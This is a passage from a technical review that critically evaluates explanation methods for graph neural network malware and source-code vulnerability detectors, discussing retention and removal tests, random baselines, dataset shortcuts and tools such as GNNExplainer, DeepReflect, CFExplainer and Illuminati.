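These percentages look better than they are. The collection had 2,313 malicious programs and 520 harmless ones, so a detector that called every program malicious would be right 82% of the time. The 75% result is below that, and the 92% result is only ten points above it. The twelve-class test of CFGExplainer was much harder to pass by chance.

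Mohammadian and colleagues suggest that graph structure may explain the difference between the two kinds of graph, but the node descriptions differed too. The function call graphs used function names, converted to numbers by a language model, while the control flow graphs used encoded instructions. A few informative names might be enough to keep the verdict, whatever the structure. The researchers didn't run a removal test, so the results also don't show whether the selected edges were necessary.

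### When the highlighted part falls into pieces

The usual way to turn edge scores into a subgraph is to take the highest-scoring edges wherever they are, which may produce dozens of disconnected fragments. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* proposes Greedy Edge-wise Composition (GEC), which keeps the explanation connected by starting with the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that touches the part already selected.

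GEC improved accuracy for all five explainers. GNNExplainer gained the most, and its accuracy almost doubled for most subgraph sizes. Its poor results with the usual method were therefore due to both its edge scores and how the subgraph was assembled. The same may be true of its 17% in the CFGExplainer experiment, although CFGExplainer's own selections can also be disconnected.

Accuracy almost doubled, so it must have started at around 50% or less. But about 81% of the programs in this study were malicious, so the detector must have classified many malicious fragments as harmless. The authors suggest that it performs badly on scattered pieces because it was trained on connected graphs. If so, GEC may help only because a connected piece looks more like a program. The study doesn't compare GEC with a connected piece of the same size grown from a random edge, which would show how much of the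 gain comes from the scores.

Connecting the pieces can also make an explanation worse. In the password stealer from the previous section, integrated gradients gives a score of 0.25 to two edges on each route and 0 to the rest. With room for four edges, the usual method selects both routes. GEC selects one route and then has to spend its other two edges on jumps with a score of 0:

| Selection of four edges | What it contains | Retention score | Removal score |
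|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Both routes, in two pieces | 0 | 1 |
| GEC | One route and two unimportant jumps | 0 | 0 |

Both selections keep the verdict, so the retention test doesn't distinguish between them. With six edges, GEC could include both routes only if it happened to select the right jumps from those with a score of 0.

The same study introduces RankFusion, which combines the edge rankings of two explainers, in this case integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. If an edge's two ranks are close, RankFusion uses the larger one. Otherwise, it uses the rank from whichever explainer had the higher accuracy at that size. For example, if ranks count as close when they differ by less than 10, an edge ranked 4th and 9th gets rank 9, while one ranked 4th and 60th gets the more accurate explainer's rank.

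RankFusion was more accurate than either explainer at every size, but its lead over integrated gradients was modest. The method chooses between the explainers by their accuracy, which the final comparison also measures. If the researchers used the same programs to make that choice and to run the comparison, this could account for some of the gain.

To test consistency, they made 20 altered versions of every graph by deleting about 1% of its blocks or edges, plus a few more. They kept the versions that the model treated almost the same as the original, and recorded how much the retention and removal scores varied. The removal scores varied little, and the retention scores somewhat more. This shows that the explanations stayed about equally good by those measures, but not that they highlighted the same code. For example, in the password stealer, an explainer that switched from one route to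 the other would get the same two scores.

### From blocks to single instructions

A basic block can contain dozens of instructions, and if a detector adds them up into one vector, an analyst can't tell which one mattered. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) replaces each block with a chain of its instructions. Jumps into the block lead to the first instruction, and jumps out of it start from the last. In this Assembly Flow Graph, the four-block program becomes eight nodes and eight edges.

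Real programs become so large that training on them is often impractical, so Higgins and colleagues first reduce them by a procedure they call Meta-Coarsening:

1. Merge neighbouring blocks of the control flow graph into larger nodes.
2. Train a detector on these smaller graphs, and use integrated gradients to find the most important part, up to about 10% of the nodes.
3. Convert that part back into individual instructions.
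4. Train a second detector on the instruction graphs alone, and explain its verdicts with integrated gradients.

The second detector has never been given a whole program. Its explanation shows which instructions affect its own verdict on the selected part, and these may differ from the instructions that affected the first detector's verdict on the program.

The second detector was still 88.7% accurate without merging, compared with 90.1% for the first. The selected parts therefore contain enough information to separate most malicious programs from harmless ones. But a newly trained detector can learn from any difference between the two groups of parts, including size and shape. Training it on randomly chosen parts would have shown how much the selection contributed.

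The explanations did much worse at the instruction level. The table shows the share of correctly classified programs whose label changed in each test, both without merging and with the setting that Higgins and colleagues rate best, which uses Kron reduction to shrink the graph by a quarter.

| Graph | What the explanation marks | Label changed when only the explanation was kept | Label changed when the explanation was removed |
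|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | Blocks | 10.6% | 62.1% |
| No merging | Instructions | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Shrunk by a quarter | Merged blocks | 8.3% | 67.5% |
| Shrunk by a quarter | Instructions | 4.2% | 3.0% |

In both block-level explanations, the marked blocks are usually enough to keep the label, and removing them usually changes it. The marked instructions are also enough to keep the label, but removing them changes it in only 3% to 5% of programs. Either the evidence is spread over many instructions, or the explainer marked the wrong ones.

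Higgins and colleagues interpret the low figures as a success. They argue that once the first stage has found a part that is both sufficient and necessary, it should be very hard to find a smaller part within it that is also both. They combine the two tests into one score for each level (the harmonic mean of the removal score and one minus the retention score) and subtract the instruction score from the block score. The best setting gets 0.770 − 0.057 = 0.713.

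That might be a reason not to expect a high score for instructions, but it doesn't justify rewarding a low one. An explainer that marked instructions at random would probably also score low, and the final result would look excellent. The experiment shows that a GNN can assign importance to single instructions, which is new for this kind of detector, but not that the instructions with the highest importance are the ones that matter.

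### What else could keep the verdict

The studies of graph reduction, consistency and single instructions all come from one group at the University of New Brunswick. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection, Explainability* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) presents six of the group's projects as one line of research. These include the reduction and consistency studies, the stacked detector described earlier, and SubMatch, which matches parts of a program with stored examples. The projects share authors, software and programs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies from independent groups.

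The harmless programs in all three studies come from a single collection, DikeDataset:

| Study | Malicious programs | Harmless programs | Accuracy of always answering "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadian and colleagues | 2,313 from two other collections | 520 from DikeDataset | 82% |
| *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* | 2,146 from the same two collections | 510 from DikeDataset | 81% |
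| Higgins and colleagues | 55% of the programs, from one of the two | 45%, from DikeDataset | 55% |

A detector could therefore learn to recognise DikeDataset, for instance by the start-up code of a common compiler, instead of harmless behaviour. An explanation that marked this code in a harmless program would pass both tests, because keeping only this code would preserve the harmless verdict and removing it would change the verdict to malicious.

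One result from Higgins and colleagues would fit such a shortcut. At block level, without merging, their combined score was 0.81 for harmless programs and 0.59 for malicious ones. So harmless verdicts depended more on specific parts of the program, as they would if the detector looked for signs of DikeDataset and called everything else malicious. Other explanations are possible, and Higgins and colleagues say the difference needs further research. Testing the detector on harmless programs from another source would be a fairly direct check, but none of the three studies reports such a test.

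Near-duplicates are another problem. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC DGG Dataset 2025*, which contains the graphs from the consistency study, deliberately includes programs whose graphs have identical structure. The institute suggests that malware authors may change a file to avoid detection without changing its control flow, and it leaves users to remove the copies. If copies are in both the training and the test data, a detector can do well by recognising graphs it has already seen, and the highlighted part may be whatever identifies the copy. Higgins and colleagues removed the copies, but the consistency study doesn't mention removing them.

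Differences between collections are less likely to affect CFGExplainer's experiment, because eleven of its twelve classes are malware from the same dataset. But programs in one family may share a compiler or a packer (a tool that compresses and disguises a program), and a classifier could identify the family by the traces either one leaves. The classifier could then give the same verdict from the top 20% of blocks even if they contained none of the code that steals passwords or opens a back door.

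## Tests against code known to be malicious

Comparing an explanation with code known to be malicious would show whether the explanation marks only traces of a compiler or packer. But malware has no security patches to show which lines matter, and very few samples come with their malicious code labeled.

### Why marked code is scarce

Written reports on malware are only slightly more specific than the labels, which cover whole files. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) notes that reports list the techniques a program uses but rarely name the functions that carry them out. To get a reliable reference, the researchers marked 122 functions by hand in malware source code. The compiled programs contained up to 40 times as many functions as the source, mostly library code and helper functions added by the compiler. At that ratio, a program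 written with 50 functions becomes a file with 2,000, so even if all 50 were malicious, they would make up only 2.5% of the file's functions.

Labelling malicious code is slower without source code. Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), who introduced *DeepReflect*, a tool for finding malicious functions, knew of no published dataset of individually labelled malware functions. Their analysts took 15 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer, to work out what one function did. The average sample in their collection had 664 functions, so marking all of them at that pace would take at least 166 hours. Language models help somewhat. For *BinXSight* (2026), a model drafted reference summaries of 110 programs, 19 of them malicious, but people still spent 336 hours correcting and confirming them. That is about three hours per program, and it did not include marking any functions as malicious.

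Establishing that code is harmless is even harder. *CrowdSource* (2016) examined 1,457 malware files and recorded which of 14 capabilities each one had, but never recorded that a capability was absent, because proving that a program doesn't do something is often intractable. An unmarked function may therefore be malicious code that nobody recognised, and an explainer that correctly identifies it will be penalised.

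Some researchers use programs whose malicious parts they already know. *A Multi-view Context-aware Approach to Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization* (2017) uses a dataset called MYST, because the usual Android datasets don't record which classes or methods are malicious. *MalLoc* (2025) uses a malicious app that the researchers wrote themselves. They therefore know exactly which code is malicious, but it may be easier to find than code that a criminal has tried to hide.

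### MalwareExpert and the functions that analysts annotated

*Guided Malware Sample Analysis Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used reverse engineers' existing annotations. Its system, MalwareExpert, takes the function call graph of a Windows program and describes each function by 100 numbers computed from its instructions. A GNN with eight rounds of message passing and a mean readout then classifies the program.

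On 30,000 programs, half of them malicious, the detector reached 97.3% accuracy and found 96.5% of the malware. A classifier built from decision trees and hand-designed file features reached 99.8% accuracy on the same data, so the argument for the GNN depends partly on its explanations. When Chen and colleagues replaced the numbers describing each function with zeros, the detector's accuracy fell to 68%. The detector therefore relies heavily on what the functions contain, but its explanations rank the calls between them.

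Chen and colleagues rank the calls in three ways. Edge pruning, a form of occlusion, removes a call and measures the change in the program's harmless score. Node pruning deletes both functions involved in a call, along with all their other calls. The third method is GNNExplainer, which was slower but generally gave the best results.

To judge the rankings, they used Lumina, a service through which users of the disassembler IDA Pro share function names and comments. They assumed that a reverse engineer annotates the functions that matter, and left out standard library functions. Three ransomware samples had enough annotations:

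| Sample | Functions | Calls | Annotated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 468 | 783 | 43 |
| Phobos | 291 | 807 | 30 |
| WannaCry | 132 | 174 | 16 |

The test counts how many of the top-ranked calls it takes to "cover" every annotated function. A function is covered if an analyst can reach it from either end of a selected call within a set number of steps, forward or backward. With three steps, the top 2% of calls were enough for Phobos. (The abstract says 2% of functions, but the experiment ranks calls.)

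This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same number of calls chosen at random might do nearly as well, and Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. Two percent of Phobos's calls is 16 calls, which can involve up to 32 functions. On average, each function makes 2.8 calls and receives as many. If the paths never overlapped, three steps forward and three steps backward from a typical function would reach about 60 others, a fifth of the program. If a main function called all the others, selecting just one of its calls would be enough to cover the whole program in one step.

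The test can also be too strict, since one annotated function in a remote part of the graph can greatly increase the number of calls needed. That may have contributed to the result for WannaCry, where GNNExplainer needed 90% of the calls. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the result to their training data, which contained no ransomware. The detector may therefore have recognised WannaCry by behaviour it shares with other malware, such as making itself persistent, rather than by its file search and encryption. When they added 200 ransomware samples and retrained the detector, the figure dropped to 15%, while detection performance stayed about the same.

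If they are right, GNNExplainer may have been faithful to both detectors, and the poor match came from what the first one had learned. One detector can thus be much less useful to an analyst than another that is equally accurate. But this evidence comes from one sample and one retraining, and the 200 additions may have included close relatives of WannaCry.

Chen and colleagues also compared the highlighted functions in four samples with their own analysis and with published expert reports. In Phobos, GNNExplainer marked functions that list and encrypt files. In AZORult, a program that steals information, the marked functions led within two steps to the code that takes cookies, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. These functions are sensible places to start reading, but Chen and colleagues did not compare them with code that the explainer had ranked low. The manual reading of CFGExplainer's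 blocks also lacked this comparison.

A stricter test requires the explanation to mark the malicious code itself, not something three calls away. On this test, *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) reports that XAIDroid found 97.2% of the malicious methods in its test apps. The published F1 score of 92.9% implies that about 89% of the methods it marked were malicious. The apps included generated malware and real malware whose code people had tagged by hand. If the generated apps reused the same malicious code, they would be easier than real ones. Still, this is much stronger evidence than MalwareExpert's that graph attention can lead an analyst to malicious code.

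### SubMatch: comparing a program with stored examples

An explainer can mark a group of blocks without indicating whether they resemble anything seen before. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, try to add this information with SubMatch, which works as follows:

1. Train a GNN on control flow graphs, and run a gradient explainer on the training programs that it classifies correctly.
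2. Take a connected piece from each explanation, and store it if the GNN gives the piece the same label as the whole program.
3. When the GNN calls a new program malicious, search that program for copies of the stored pieces.
4. Add 1 to a block's score for each malicious piece it matches, and subtract 1 for each harmless piece. If it matches both kinds, ignore the harmless ones.

The last rule can hide useful information. For example, a block of start-up code that matches five harmless pieces and three malicious ones would score 3, the same as a block that matches only three malicious pieces, although the start-up code is probably ordinary.

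The experiment was small, with 115 malicious and 320 harmless programs. Of the 23 malicious programs in the test set, at most 16 contained an exact copy of a stored piece, so SubMatch had no exact match to show for at least seven. None of the 23 contained an exact copy of a harmless piece. When Shokouhinejad and colleagues also accepted similar blocks as matches, some blocks matched both malicious and harmless pieces.

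The stored pieces are called "verified", but the verification is a retention test on the same GNN. No expert checked whether the pieces do anything harmful. If the GNN had learned to recognise a packer, pieces of that packer could pass the test and enter the collection as examples of malicious behaviour, and matches with them would then look like evidence of such behaviour.

The matches also don't explain why the detector classified the new program as it did. The GNN's output determines whether SubMatch runs, but the scores depend only on the program and the stored pieces, so they would be the same if the GNN had based its classification on a different part of the program. SubMatch therefore provides a second check, though not an independent one, because the pieces came from the same GNN. Deleting the matched blocks and running the GNN again would show whether its classification depends on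 them, but Shokouhinejad and colleagues report only how many pieces and blocks matched.

The second opinion would be more useful if analysts labelled the stored pieces. Each label would then apply to every later program with a matching piece, saving scarce expert time.

### Predicting the malicious part directly

Another approach is to classify the parts of a program separately, so that the prediction itself shows which part is suspicious. Chen and colleagues describe MsDroid, an Android detector from 2022 that cuts an app's call graph into snippets around sensitive API calls. A GNN then classifies each snippet as malicious or harmless. An analyst can go straight to the flagged snippet, but someone has to choose the list of sensitive calls, and the snippets leave out malicious code that is far from any of those calls.

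DeepReflect works without a list of calls or labelled malware. Downing and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, only on harmless programs. Its input describes each basic block by 18 features, such as the numbers of arithmetic instructions and network calls. If the autoencoder reconstructs a block badly, the block is unlike the code it trained on, and DeepReflect flags the function that contains it. The flagged code is unfamiliar but not necessarily malicious. Downing and colleagues note that if none of the training programs used networking, every networking function would look unfamiliar.

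Downing and colleagues tested DeepReflect against known malicious functions and compared it with an explainer, so it is relevant here even though it isn't a GNN and gives no verdict on the whole program. They identified the malicious functions in the source code of three pieces of malware, then looked for them in the compiled files. The explainer was SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, which they applied to a neural network that classifies programs as harmless or as members of a malware family. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked functions were malicious, next to the share expected from a random choice, which is calculated from the published counts.

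| Malware | Functions | Known malicious | Random choice | SHAP | DeepReflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot | 440 | 92 | 21% | 49% | 63% |
| Pegasus | 536 | 49 | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| Carbanak | 2,236 | 56 | 2.5% | 1% | 11% |

SHAP was clearly better than chance on Rbot, slightly better on Pegasus and worse on Carbanak. Its explanations may still have been faithful, because its classifier had to tell malware families apart, and the code that distinguishes one family from another may not be the malicious code. The classifier also had fewer features than DeepReflect. But even if the explanations were faithful, they would not have helped an analyst find the malicious code in Carbanak.

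The reference labels had errors too. Downing and colleagues couldn't locate 14% to 30% of the malicious functions in the compiled files and had to count them as harmless. They also found that some apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes. For example, one function labelled harmless erased the history of remote desktop connections, which can hide an attacker's activity. Correcting such mistakes improves the labels, but if researchers recheck only what their own tool flagged, the corrections can only raise its score.

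### Trials with analysts

Downing and colleagues then ran DeepReflect on more than 25,000 malware samples and asked five analysts, with two to seven years of experience, to examine 177 of the functions it flagged. They report agreed labels for 119 of these functions, of which 60.5% were malicious and the rest harmless. At least some of the other 58 appear to have been left out because the analysts disagreed, so even expert labels depend partly on judgement.

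On average, the tool flagged 24 of a sample's 664 functions. Downing and colleagues report an average reduction of 85% in the number of functions to read. But flagged functions were much longer, averaging 96 basic blocks compared with 17 for all functions, perhaps because a long function has more chances to contain an unfamiliar block. Measured in blocks, an analyst would still have to read about a fifth of the code. This estimate is rough because the published block counts are inconsistent, with more blocks listed for the largest flagged function than for the largest function overall.

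The analysts checked the tool's output, but nobody timed them with and without it, so the trial doesn't show how much work it saves. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) came closer to what is needed when they studied how language models help with reverse engineering, recording how 48 people worked on two test programs. An equivalent trial for explanations would give some malware analysts the highlighted functions and others a random selection of the same size.

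Ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *MALSIGHT* (2024), ten people rated machine-written summaries of 79 important malware functions as unusable (0), partly usable (0.5) or usable (1). The average was 0.6, so the summaries were of some help, but raters could also give a high rating to a summary that was clear but wrong.

### From flagged parts to a verdict on the program

When a classifier flags part of an app, an analyst still needs to know why. Suppose an app has a snippet of four functions that read the contacts, write a log entry, format some text and send a text message. A classifier gives the snippet a 0.93 probability of being malicious. The probability is 0.92 without the log function and 0.20 without the function that reads the contacts. From the flag alone, the analyst would know where to look but not that the contacts mattered, since the classifier might have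 flagged any snippet that sends messages. The GNN treats the snippet as a small graph and gives it a graph-level verdict, so MsDroid also looks for the important calls inside each snippet, much as GNNExplainer does.

The verdicts on individual snippets also have to be combined into one for the whole app. The simplest rule is to call the app malicious if any snippet is flagged. But if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless snippets and its errors are independent, a harmless app with 50 snippets has a 39% chance of a false alarm. At the setting that Downing and colleagues used for their large collection, DeepReflect flagged about 5% of harmless functions, so this rule would call almost every large program malicious. Averaging the probabilities can instead miss a malicious app. If one snippet has a 0.95 probability of being malicious and the other 49 have 0.02, the average is only 0.04.

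Neither rule helps when the harm comes from a combination of snippets. One snippet might save the contacts to a file and another might upload files, and many harmless apps do one or the other. A network that reads all the snippets together could learn that the pair is suspicious, but its verdict would again be about the whole app, and the explanation would need to include both snippets.

*Enhancing Malware Detection for Android Apps* reverses the order. Its system, AMCDroid, first classifies the whole app and looks for malicious components only if the app is flagged. This prevents a single wrongly flagged component from getting a harmless app labeled malicious. But because the search is a separate step, the components it finds may not be the ones that led to the app's classification.

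### Evidence logs from malware-analysis agents

Language-model agents justify their verdicts in words. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a 2025 prototype that runs decompilers and other tools on a file and records the results in a "chain of evidence". A separate tool checks the final report's claims against this record, and in one case it flagged a claim about anti-debugging code as unsupported. An attribution comes from the detector's own calculation, but it only attaches a number to a block or a call, so the analyst has to work out what the code does. The agent's log describes what each function does, and an analyst can check those descriptions against the code. However, even if they are all true, the log doesn't show which of them led to the verdict. *Malaika* (2026) warns that an agent can reach the right verdict from incomplete or irrelevant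 evidence. In *MARS* (2026), a language model only extracts claims about the file, and a fixed scoring rule turns them into a verdict. Anyone can then calculate how much each claim counted, although the claims may still be wrong.

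## Tests against lines of source code known to be vulnerable

A vulnerability detector typically classifies a whole function, but a later patch shows which lines the developers changed to repair it. Those lines can serve as a reference explanation. Big-Vul, a dataset that three of the studies below use, has 10,900 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repairs. Researchers can therefore check many explanations line by line without new expert labels, whereas malware analysts have to mark malicious functions by hand.

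### What a patch marks and what it misses

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, distinguish the lines that trigger a vulnerability from the lines that fix it. A program adapted from one of their examples shows why they can differ:

```
1  char *data = new char[50];
2  char dest[100];
3  memmove(dest, data, sizeof(dest));
```

The program copies 100 bytes out of an array that holds 50. The fault occurs on line 3, but a developer could fix it by enlarging `data` on line 1, shrinking `dest` on line 2, or copying fewer bytes on line 3. The patch marks only the line that the developer changed. If that was line 1, an explanation that marks line 3 counts as wrong, even though it would lead an analyst to the faulty copy.

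The developer could also insert a size check before line 3 without changing the existing lines. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only deleted or modified lines, so the test can be impossible to pass because the vulnerable version has no line to match. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) accepts any statement with a data or control dependency on an added line. This can make the test very easy. A check on the size of `dest` depends on line 2 and controls line 3, so two of the three lines would count as correct.

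Patches also include changes unrelated to the vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit by Croft and colleagues that found labelling error rates of 20% to 71% in datasets of real code. Some functions appear as both vulnerable and repaired because a second patch changed them.

### Twelve explainers and a random baseline

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, compared twelve explainers on three detectors. They ran a removal test, deleting between 1% and 75% of the nodes in order of importance and recording how much accuracy the detector lost. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. They used no reference explanations because these rarely exist in practice, although two of their three datasets came from patches.

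| Detector | Accuracy | Best explainer | Its score | Random choice | Explainers worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 56% | Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 of 12 |
| ReVeal | 85% | Class activation maps | 0.29 | 0.18 | 11 of 12 |
| BGNN4VD | 88% | SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.19 | 3 of 12 |

A different explainer did best on each detector. Class activation maps, which weight the last layer's node vectors by their effect on the output, came first on ReVeal but tied for last on BGNN4VD. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did the reverse. On ReVeal, every explainer except class activation maps did worse than a random choice of nodes. The low scores on Devign are less surprising, because the version of that detector used in the test was barely better than guessing.

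One cause may be that many explanations gave most of their weight to the root of the syntax tree, which only marks where the function begins. Deleting the root nodes lowered accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, so the detectors apparently relied on them much less than the explanations suggested.

Ganz and colleagues nevertheless recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, because these two marked fewer nodes and gave more weight to meaningful edges such as data flow. They also argue that graph-specific explainers tend to mark different types of node in vulnerable and safe code. But random choice scored higher than both explainers on that measure for all three detectors. Their recommendation may still be right, but a removal test can't show whether an explainer finds the faulty lines.

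### IVDetect: at least one relevant statement

Li and colleagues compared explanations with patches. Their detector, IVDetect, represents each function as a program dependence graph whose nodes are statements, and GNNExplainer selects the statements to show as the explanation. They trained the detector on two datasets and tested the explanations on a third, Big-Vul. They also tried a gradient method and attention weights in place of GNNExplainer.

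The score is the share of explanations that contain at least one statement related to the fix:

| Statements shown | GNNExplainer | Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 67% | 65% |

GNNExplainer does better than two alternatives at every explanation size, but its 67% does not show that it is good at finding vulnerable code. An explanation of five statements counts as fully correct even if only one is relevant, and Li and colleagues report no random baseline. In a function with 25 statements, five of them related to the fix, a random choice of five would include at least one related statement 71% of the time. Their lenient rule for added lines makes that many related statements quite possible.

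Li and colleagues say that they used statements fixed by patches as labels to train the interpretation model, but GNNExplainer normally needs no labels. If the patches influenced the explanations, a match between them and other patches is weaker evidence about what the detector used.

The score covers only vulnerable functions that the detector flagged correctly. When trained and tested on Big-Vul, IVDetect had a precision of 23%, meaning that only 23 of every 100 functions it flagged were vulnerable. If the explanations were equally good in that setting, only about 15 of every 100 flagged functions would have an explanation that overlapped with a real fix.

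### The smallest change that flips the verdict

GNNExplainer looks for a part of the graph that is enough to keep the model's prediction the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that would reverse the prediction. For the password stealer with two routes, that change would cut one edge in each route, so the explanation would reveal both.

Chu and colleagues apply this idea to vulnerability detectors. Their method, CFExplainer, gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, as GNNExplainer does, but minimises

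$$\alpha\, P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \tilde{A}) + (1-\alpha)\, D(\tilde{A}, A)$$

Here $A$ is the original table of edges, $\tilde{A}$ is the weighted one, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The first term rewards weights that make the function look safe, and the second penalises unnecessary changes. CFExplainer then selects the eight edges with the lowest weights. It can also try every combination of these edges to find smaller changes that change the prediction.

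Their opening example is a fault in the video software FFmpeg. The program reads a size from a server's reply and, without checking it, uses it to calculate how much to write to memory. A negative size makes the program write outside the buffer. An ordinary explanation might highlight the write, where the damage happens. The counterfactual cuts only the data flow from where the size is read to the calculation, which points the developer to the unchecked value.

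However, the program needs the size, so a programmer has to add a check for negative values rather than cut that flow. CFExplainer can suggest where to look, but it can't suggest what code to add because it only deletes edges.

A change that makes a detector classify a function as safe may leave the vulnerability in place, and a real repair may not change the classification. Cheng and colleagues showed that real repairs can be missed by repairing vulnerable functions by hand in ways that the training data didn't contain. The seven detectors they tested, four of them GNNs, classified only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as safe. Their accuracy was 55 to 87 percentage points higher on the dataset's own repairs. The detectors had apparently learned what the usual repairs look like, so a counterfactual explanation of such a detector may only show how to imitate a usual repair.

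Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer and six other explainers on Big-Vul with four types of GNN. Each could select eight edges. The table shows averages over the four detectors, calculated from their published results:

| Explainer | Explanations that include a changed line | Share of marked lines that the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| CFExplainer | 59% | 14% |
| GNNExplainer | 57% | 13% |
| GNN-LRP | 55% | 13% |
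| DeepLIFT | 51% | 13% |
| PGExplainer | 47% | 12% |
| GradCAM | 47% | 13% |
| SubgraphX | 41% | 12% |

GNN-LRP divides the prediction among paths through the graph, DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input, and GradCAM uses gradients at the last message-passing layer.

CFExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer is small, and the two tie on one of the four detectors. The first column also seems misleading, because the second shows that about one marked line in eight was in the patch, whatever the method. The methods with more hits probably just marked more lines, since eight scattered edges can touch 16 statements, while eight edges in one connected piece touch nine at most. Chu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen edges, so one in eight might simply be the share of changed lines in these functions.

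CFExplainer beat all the other methods on the removal test at every size. This result is less impressive because CFExplainer searches for edges whose removal changes the model's prediction.

Chu and colleagues warn that their explainer depends on a reliable detector, but their detectors were weak, with accuracies of 71% to 72%. The detectors' published precision and recall imply that about a third of the test functions were vulnerable, so calling every function safe would have been right about 67% of the time.

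### Coca: retraining the detector before explaining it

*Coca* (Cao, Lo and colleagues, 2024) starts from this dependence on the detector. If renaming a variable can change the detector's prediction, an explanation may highlight the variable's name even when the function is vulnerable.

The first part of Coca, the Trainer, rewrites each function in ways that preserve its behaviour. It can do the following:

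- rename functions or variables
- swap the operands of a logical operation
- reorder independent statements
- exchange `for` and `while` loops
- swap the two branches of a condition
- replace a `switch` with `if` statements.

It then trains the detector with contrastive learning to give similar vectors to functions that are versions of one another or have the same label, and different vectors to the rest.

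The detector DeepWuKong replaces variable names with numbered placeholders. Cheng and colleagues found that a flaw in this step gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function. When they changed the numbering by hand, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions. Training on renamed variables should make a detector less sensitive to the numbering, but it wouldn't remove other shortcuts, such as recognising the project a function came from.

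Coca's second part, the Explainer, looks for statements that preserve the verdict when kept and reverse it when removed. Cao and colleagues want explanations to cover the relevant code with few other statements. They argue that searching only for code sufficient to preserve the verdict tends to select too much, while searching only for a minimal change that reverses it can miss part of the fault.

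Cao and colleagues report better detection and better explanations on three existing detectors, Devign, ReVeal and DeepWuKong. They describe their goal as explaining off-the-shelf detectors after the fact, but the Trainer produces a new detector. The new detector's explanations may be more useful, but they don't show why the original detector flagged a function. Explaining the original detector's decisions would require using the Explainer alone.

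### Illuminati: scoring edges, attributes and nodes

*ILLUMINATI* (He, Ji and Huang, 2023) presents an explainer designed for security applications in which an analyst needs to know which statements mattered and what in them mattered. GNNExplainer can score node features, but it gives each feature the same score at every node, so the keyword `free` gets the same score in every statement even if it matters in only one. Illuminati instead learns a separate score for every attribute of every node and for every edge.

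It trains both masks together to preserve the verdict. To avoid the problem of fractional edges, it uses a random procedure that often sets the working weights to exactly 0 or 1, while keeping smoother scores for the ranking. It then computes a score for each node:

1. Combine the node's attribute scores into one number. In the basic version this is their geometric mean, so scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.
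2. Multiply the sender's number by the edge's score to get the importance of each message. If the node's outgoing edges have scores of 0.5 and 0.9, its messages score 0.30 and 0.54.
3. Do the same for incoming messages. A neighbour with an attribute score of 0.8 and an edge of 0.7 sends a message with a score of 0.56.
4. Combine the outgoing messages, then the incoming ones, and then the two results. If each step takes the maximum, this node scores 0.56.

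In this invented example, the final score comes from the neighbour's message. A statement can therefore rank highly because of what a connected statement contains, and the analyst may need to look at both statements.

The experiments covered two kinds of fault in smart contracts and three in C and C++ programs: freeing memory twice, using memory after freeing it, and following a null pointer. The C and C++ programs came from Juliet, a collection of synthetic test cases, so these tests involve no patches. He and colleagues kept the top half of the nodes in each contract and the top six nodes in each program. These are averages over the five datasets:

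| Explainer | Verdict unchanged when only the explanation is kept | Verdict unchanged when the explanation is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminati | 88% | 59% |
| PGExplainer | 84% | 65% |
| GNNExplainer | 79% | 71% |
| PGM-Explainer | 69% | 81% |

Higher scores are better in the first column, and lower scores are better in the second. PGM-Explainer alters nodes at random and fits a probabilistic model to the effects. Illuminati's retention score, according to the paper's abstract, is 87.6%, about 4 percentage points above the 83.6% average of PGExplainer, the best of its three competitors. The abstract reports a lead of 10.3 points over "others" because it uses the three competitors' mean, 77.3%.

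A comparison within Illuminati supports its main idea more clearly. On average, node scores based on edges alone preserved the verdict in 79% of cases, scores based on attributes alone in 80%, and scores combining both in 88%.

The small size of the graphs weakens the retention test. The average contract has four or five nodes, and the average program has between 9 and 18, depending on the fault. Keeping six of nine nodes leaves two thirds of the program, so many poor selections would still include the faulty statements. In a contract with four nodes, a random choice of two has a five in six chance of including at least one node from any given pair.

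Second, the contract detector classifies an empty graph as vulnerable by default, and the program detector classifies it as benign. If half the graphs had the default verdict, an explainer that selected nothing would score 50%. One that preserved the verdict on all of those graphs and on 75% of the others would score about 88%, the same as Illuminati. Default verdicts also tend to stay the same in the removal test, because removing code brings the graph closer to an empty one.

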